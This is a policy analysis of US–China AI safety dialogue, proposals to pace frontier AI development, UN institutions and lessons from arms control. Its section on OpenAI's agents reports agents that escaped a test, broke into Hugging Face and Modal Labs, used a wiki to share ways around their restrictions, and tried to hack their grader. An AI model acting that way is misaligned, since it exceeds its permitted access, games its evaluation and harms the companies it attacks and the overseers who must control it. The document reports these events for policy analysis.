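American officials have wrongly suspected a rival state of a cyberattack before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Investigators took several weeks to identify them, but an automated attack could force leaders to decide how to respond much sooner.

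### The dispute over what the talks are for

American specialists disagree about how much the dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to meet regularly and share ways of testing and securing models. Neither country would make concessions or safeguards conditional on the other's. The talks would start with hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and turn to red lines only after the two sides had built some trust.

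The exchange would involve almost no promises, so it would avoid arguments about who had broken one. It could also let each side judge how seriously the other takes a danger. But it would not oblige either government to improve its safeguards, and a weakest-link problem requires both to do so.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours parallel action, which requires no bargain between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his idea, and the exchange they propose could help each country decide what to do at home. Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then write its own rules. This is more demanding than sharing information, but each could still relax its rules if it fell behind.

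The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks, more ambitiously, that the talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. In his contribution to the DigiChina forum, he also urged Washington to consider including China in efforts to defend critical infrastructure. The governments have since agreed to the incident channel, which is part of what he wanted, but have published no red lines.

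Some of Triolo's red lines would be easier to accept than others. Both governments can oppose helping a terrorist make a pathogen, but a limit on AI-enabled hacking would also restrict their own spies, which neither has shown much willingness to accept. MacCarthy and Schonander think his whole list is too ambitious for the next stage of talks.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that restrict AI development itself. He would seek some constraints on China and accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Of the four proposals, his would do the most to reduce dangers that come from powerful models rather than from the people using them. It would also need the most verification, because a country that secretly broke the limits could gain an advantage over one that kept them.

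### Export controls and the race for leadership

McGuire wants to tighten controls on chip exports to preserve the largest possible American lead, and argues that this need not prevent cooperation on safety. He, MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the AI dialogue should not cover export controls. Their reasons make sense, since a dispute over chips could easily take up every meeting. But under McGuire's approach, Washington would ask Beijing to accept limits on its AI in the talks while restricting its access to chips outside them. Chinese officials would probably see both as attempts to hold China back.

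The present arrangement makes AI harder to separate from trade. Bessent and He discuss AI and also negotiate over tariffs, and the AI dialogue held its first session within the trade consultations. This gives AI a regular place in meetings that both governments want to hold, but it also makes it easy for either one to protest about chips by delaying the work on AI.

China has used cooperation in this way before. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended joint work with the United States against drugs and other cross-border crime, and cancelled several military talks. The drug work resumed after the 2023 summit in California. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry reported that the two countries had recently solved multiple drug cases together and caught dozens of suspects. Cooperation against crime can recover from a political dispute,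 but a gap of more than a year would be disastrous for an emergency channel.

The chip restrictions of November 2026 did not have that effect, at least not immediately. Trump and Xi met three days later, and Xi still called for cooperation on safety. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as one of several threats to the improvement in relations. An exchange of testing methods could probably survive a moderate dispute, and so could parallel action, which does not depend on concessions. Triolo's crisis mechanism would be most valuable during a severe dispute, but one side might then be tempted to suspend it.

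The race for leadership hinders cooperation even when chips are not on the agenda. If the two sides exchange testing methods, each has reason to withhold whatever could help the other build a better model. Under parallel action, a government may not want to slow its own companies with strict safeguards. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. That makes McGuire's limits on American development especially hard to imagine under this administration. Several leaders of American AI companies have been more willing to consider slowing down.

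After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent used the danger from hackers to argue for competition, saying that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead may help American defenders find flaws first, but criminals would still have the models they had downloaded. Making fewer such models available to them requires cooperation from Chinese developers, who are less likely to cooperate if the stated aim is to keep them behind.

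Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so AI may get little of their time. Their officials could finish setting up the incident channel without resolving the trade issues. They would need to name an office on each side, agree on a few kinds of incident to cover and make a test call. If the two governments cannot manage this, they are very unlikely to agree on red lines or limits on development.

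## Calls for wider agreements: slowing frontier AI and building UN institutions

Even a working incident channel would leave companies free to build more powerful models as fast as they can. Some critics of the narrow agenda think this speed is the main danger, and during 2026 many of the people who build the models came to agree. Other critics object that a few powerful countries are deciding matters that affect everyone.

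### Proposals to pace frontier development

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

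The signatories argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown but, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The legislators behind three state AI safety laws soon went further. In a 4 September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work.

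A week later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because some such agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

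Anthropic took the first step on its own. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to help authoritarian states.

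Such a wait would be a fairly mild limit now, but a much stricter one if AI research began to accelerate rapidly. If a company needs six months to build each new model, an extra three months makes the cycle nine months long and cuts the pace by a third. If AI systems eventually did the same work in one month, the cycle would grow to four months, cutting the pace by three-quarters.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Some critics distrust their motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory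 capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Costly audits could hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, but a compulsory wait would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

### Why Washington and Beijing both objected

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for one. He described people who wanted to slow AI as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). His administration has accepted lighter measures, including a voluntary review of models before release, and Amodei says a White House accord on super intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Democrats will control both houses of Congress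 from January, which may improve the chances of a law, but the November proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had written that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that he wanted both countries to slow down with China behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the argument contradictory even from an American point of view, because if AI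 may escape human control, it is unclear why the country that leads in AI should expect to control it.

The Chinese objection does not seem to rest on a misunderstanding. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly describes an earlier version of Anthropic's idea as a joint, verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries, which could not last unless both the United States and China took part.

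The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would start by slowing American companies. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would then slow too, because they would have weaker American models to distill from and less worth stealing. This argument is awkward for the Trump administration, which considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is true, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Trump suggests. If Chinese companies progress mainly through their own work, Trump has more reason to fear losing the lead, but ending distillation would do less to hold them back.

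A more modest proposal is to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing to one. IFP recommends that the US–China dialogue draw up guidelines for managing very rapid gains in AI ability and start work on ways to verify them. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly called for the September talks to define the most urgent concerns and discuss sharing research. The text the two governments published that month includes neither proposal but doesn't rule them out.

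### What the OpenAI agents did

Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents had already gone beyond their limits that spring, when they used an abandoned German software wiki as a message board, posting about 18,000 times, partly to share ways around their restrictions (Khalid, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*). The agents that escaped from a test in July broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack either company. Some gave up their own chances so the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the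 system that was grading them.

The attack injured nobody and did very little economic damage. Its main effect was on opinion in the industry. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", paused OpenAI's training of new models, and began to talk about giving society time to adapt. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic later found its own models had also compromised three other organisations in the same month.

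The OpenAI agents clearly acted against their operators' wishes, but they are an incomplete example of loss of control because OpenAI could apparently shut them down once it understood what they were doing. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess about how quickly abilities will grow, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. But the incident showed that agents can coordinate a real attack for a purpose nobody gave them.

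Measures aimed at criminals would not have prevented any of this. The agents belonged to the developer, which was testing them, and not to customers with false identities or people using a stolen model. An agenda limited to non-state actors therefore leaves out a danger that has already caused real break-ins.

### Whether loss of control is a shared danger

The Hungarian legal scholar Judit Bayer thinks a narrow agreement on shared dangers is the best place to start. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), she compares a runaway AI to an alien invasion, which would threaten every government whatever its politics. She proposes a treaty organisation of states and companies whose only aim would be to prevent an AI catastrophe. It would set basic safety requirements, watch for dangerous developments and respond to crises, and it would deliberately leave out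 human rights. Members could add other subjects later.

To give this organisation some power, Bayer suggests a central register of the interfaces that let advanced models connect to other software. It could suspend access for anyone who broke the rules. This might restrain some commercial services, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which found their own way out of a test. It would also do little about an open-weight model running on its owner's computers.

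Bayer believes that if states cannot agree even on this, some of them must be planning to use autonomous AI against their enemies. A less sinister explanation is that two governments can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about whether preventing it is worth what they would have to give up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm to each of two countries, and that an unrestrained AI race has a probability *q* of causing one. A joint slowdown would reduce the probability to a quarter of *q*, sparing each country 750*q* units of harm on average. It would also delay the benefits of AI, which would set each country back 30 units. A country would therefore find the slowdown worthwhile if it believed *q* was above 4 per cent. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent would refuse, even though a catastrophe would harm its country as much as its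 rival.

If one country is ahead and expects to gain another 60 from its lead if the race continues, it would give up 90 by slowing down, and *q* must be above 12 per cent to justify that. If both governments put the risk at 10 per cent, the one behind would accept the slowdown and the one ahead would refuse. Trump's public remarks suggest that he values the American lead very highly and thinks the danger manageable, so better evidence about the risk might not be enough to persuade him.

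Loss of control nonetheless belongs on a narrow list, provided that the measures require little sacrifice. The United States and China could warn each other about escaped agents, agree on how developers should isolate hacking tests from the internet, and compare ways of detecting agents that hide what they are doing. None of these steps requires either country to give up a lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent has named runaway agents as a concern, and Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control.

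A slowdown differs from a narrow agreement because it restrains the governments' own companies, and a country that cheated could pull ahead. Embedded evaluators might be able to check compliance within one country. But the United States would be unlikely to trust Chinese evaluators' reports on a Chinese laboratory, and China would be at least as reluctant to admit American evaluators.

### Chatham House's case for preparing for a crisis

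In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, concluded in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the obstacles to a broad agreement would probably last until something went badly wrong. They say that limited cooperation is possible in narrow fields, but they think governments will accept binding global rules only when doing nothing has become too damaging.

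They give several reasons. The United States sees no need to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods. Many other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Regulators also lack the money and skilled staff to test what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, while forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026. People also increasingly disagree about which experts and institutions to believe, so governments may not accept the same account of the danger.

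Wilkinson and colleagues examined three past crises to see when a disaster leads to lasting rules. The 2007–08 financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood how the damage was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and imposed stricter capital requirements on banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

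The WannaCry attack of 2017 led to a smaller response. WannaCry cost Britain's health service £92 million, and the British government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits to cyberattacks, but it produced few new arrangements because no institution had the authority to create them.

Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but it did not produce a strong international system. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another, and many citizens distrusted the experts. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when a disaster does undeniable harm to all the major powers alike, in a field with respected experts and working institutions.

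By these standards, the Hugging Face attack was unlikely to produce a treaty. The harm was small and fell mainly on a few companies, and everyone could see whose agents were responsible. Even a worse incident might lead to blame before cooperation. If an American company's agents shut down Chinese hospitals, China would probably treat this as an American offence, much as governments quarrelled over the origins of Covid-19. But blame doesn't always prevent agreement. The Soviet Union was plainly responsible for Chernobyl, and states still adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within months.

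Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly, with agreed red lines and parts that suit different kinds of emergency. They cite an American draft on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments adopted a version of it in 2016. They also want governments to give national AI institutes formal duties in an emergency, require developers to build in ways of shutting systems down, and hold exercises in which officials practise explaining a crisis to the public.

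This plan's weakness is that it depends on a crisis large enough to change minds but small enough to leave time for repairs. If a runaway system did irreversible damage, an agreement afterwards would come too late. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that preventing a crisis would be better than preparing for one. Their proposals are still useful if no crisis comes, because drafting a treaty takes little effort and helps governments see where they disagree.

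### The UN bodies and China's proposed organisation

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that states cannot make or enforce agreements without some shared understanding of the risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an attempt to build that understanding. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to civilian uses of AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research, but cannot make rules. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

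Almost every government that took part in the vote accepted a panel that only reports evidence, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, did not. The panel may still influence specialists in Washington who want a source that neither American companies nor China controls. Getting information will be harder, because developers decide what outsiders learn about their unreleased models.

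The Security Council has more formal power, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution that would bind them. Its September 2026 meeting on AI as a threat to peace became partly an argument about who would be allowed to have the technology, and Pakistan and the head of Hugging Face both argued for wider access.

China has tried to lead on access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing presents the organisation as a way to share technology and training with developing countries and to coordinate rules. It would also give Chinese companies customers and let China influence technical standards.

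Such an organisation could help prevent misuse if its members adopted common safeguards in return for access to models. But a body led by China is unlikely to attract the United States, which rejects global governance of AI even under the UN. If each power then formed its own group of countries, attackers could seek out the one with weaker rules. China insists that the UN should remain the main channel, so it at least has a reason to let its organisation work with the UN.

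### The fear of losing access

Developing countries have practical reasons to worry about rules that two powers make for security. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June showed that one government's order can cut off customers everywhere. Open-weight models protect users against such orders, but they are also the models that a US–China agreement against misuse would be most likely to restrict.

Suppose Washington and Beijing delayed the release of open models with strong hacking abilities by six months. A large American bank could keep using a restricted closed model to repair its software. A hospital in Kenya might have no access to that model and have to wait for an open one, while a criminal gang bought access from an illegal reseller. The delay could still make the hospital safer, because most attackers would also have to wait. But its managers could reasonably ask why nobody had consulted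 them or offered help in the meantime.

Nuclear agreements have caused a similar grievance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of supplier countries began restricting exports of sensitive equipment. The suppliers were responding to a real danger, but many developing countries thought the restrictions took back part of the bargain without their consent.

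Governments handled this better when they protected the ozone layer. Many developing countries hesitated to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, because the replacements would be expensive. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to help pay for them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI agreement could similarly offer poorer countries help repairing software at hospitals and power companies, or supervised access to a closed model while an open one was on hold.

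The United States and China may also need other countries more than they think. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers such as India, Singapore, Qatar and the Netherlands can host negotiations, cast decisive votes and control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Whether narrow agreements lead to wider ones

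Supporters of the US–China talks often defend their modest results as a beginning. The German Marshall Fund's commentary says the talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the two leaders only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging the risks. Critics fear that a small agreement lets governments claim success and removes the pressure for a larger one, and arms control offers evidence for both views.

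In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened the American and Soviet governments and probably encouraged both agreements, so the smaller one may not have led to the larger.

The test ban also shows how a narrow agreement can replace a wider one. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Radioactive fallout, which had most alarmed the public, soon declined, and so did public pressure for a complete ban. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests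 took place after the two countries signed the treaty. States did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

The history of biological and chemical weapons is more encouraging. In 1969 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because an agreement on them looked easier. The Soviet Union and others objected that a separate treaty would weaken the effort to ban chemical weapons. They eventually accepted one, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and provided for inspectors, which the earlier treaty lacks. Reaching it took 21 years and the end of the Cold War, and Iraq killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the meantime.

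The Montreal Protocol grew much faster. Its first members agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, but also to review the limits regularly as the science developed. Within three years they decided to eliminate those gases. It helped that the evidence of damage was getting stronger, that industry was developing substitutes, and that members restricted trade with countries outside the agreement.

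Small agreements that led nowhere are easier to forget, so these famous cases cannot show how often narrow cooperation grows. They do suggest that it helps when members commit to returning to the unfinished work, as they did in the ozone and biological weapons agreements. The test ban mentioned a complete ban only as an aim. They also suggest that it helps when the remaining harm is still visible, as it was while the ozone agreement grew. The test ban removed the harm that people noticed most.

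A successful AI agreement against hackers could have the same effect as the test ban. Voters notice when criminals shut down a hospital, and with fewer such attacks they might care less about how fast companies are building new models. A confidential incident channel could make this worse by letting the two governments settle dangerous failures privately. They could reduce that risk by publishing a summary of each incident after the emergency and setting a date to reconsider what the agreement leaves out. The September texts included neither measure, apart from a promise of another exchange in November.

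Time is a harder problem. The Montreal Protocol took three years to become much stronger, and Amodei fears enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, small agreements will grow too slowly, but a global treaty started today would almost certainly come too late as well. Ways of verifying a slowdown will probably take longest to develop, and the two governments could begin testing them now without promising to slow down.
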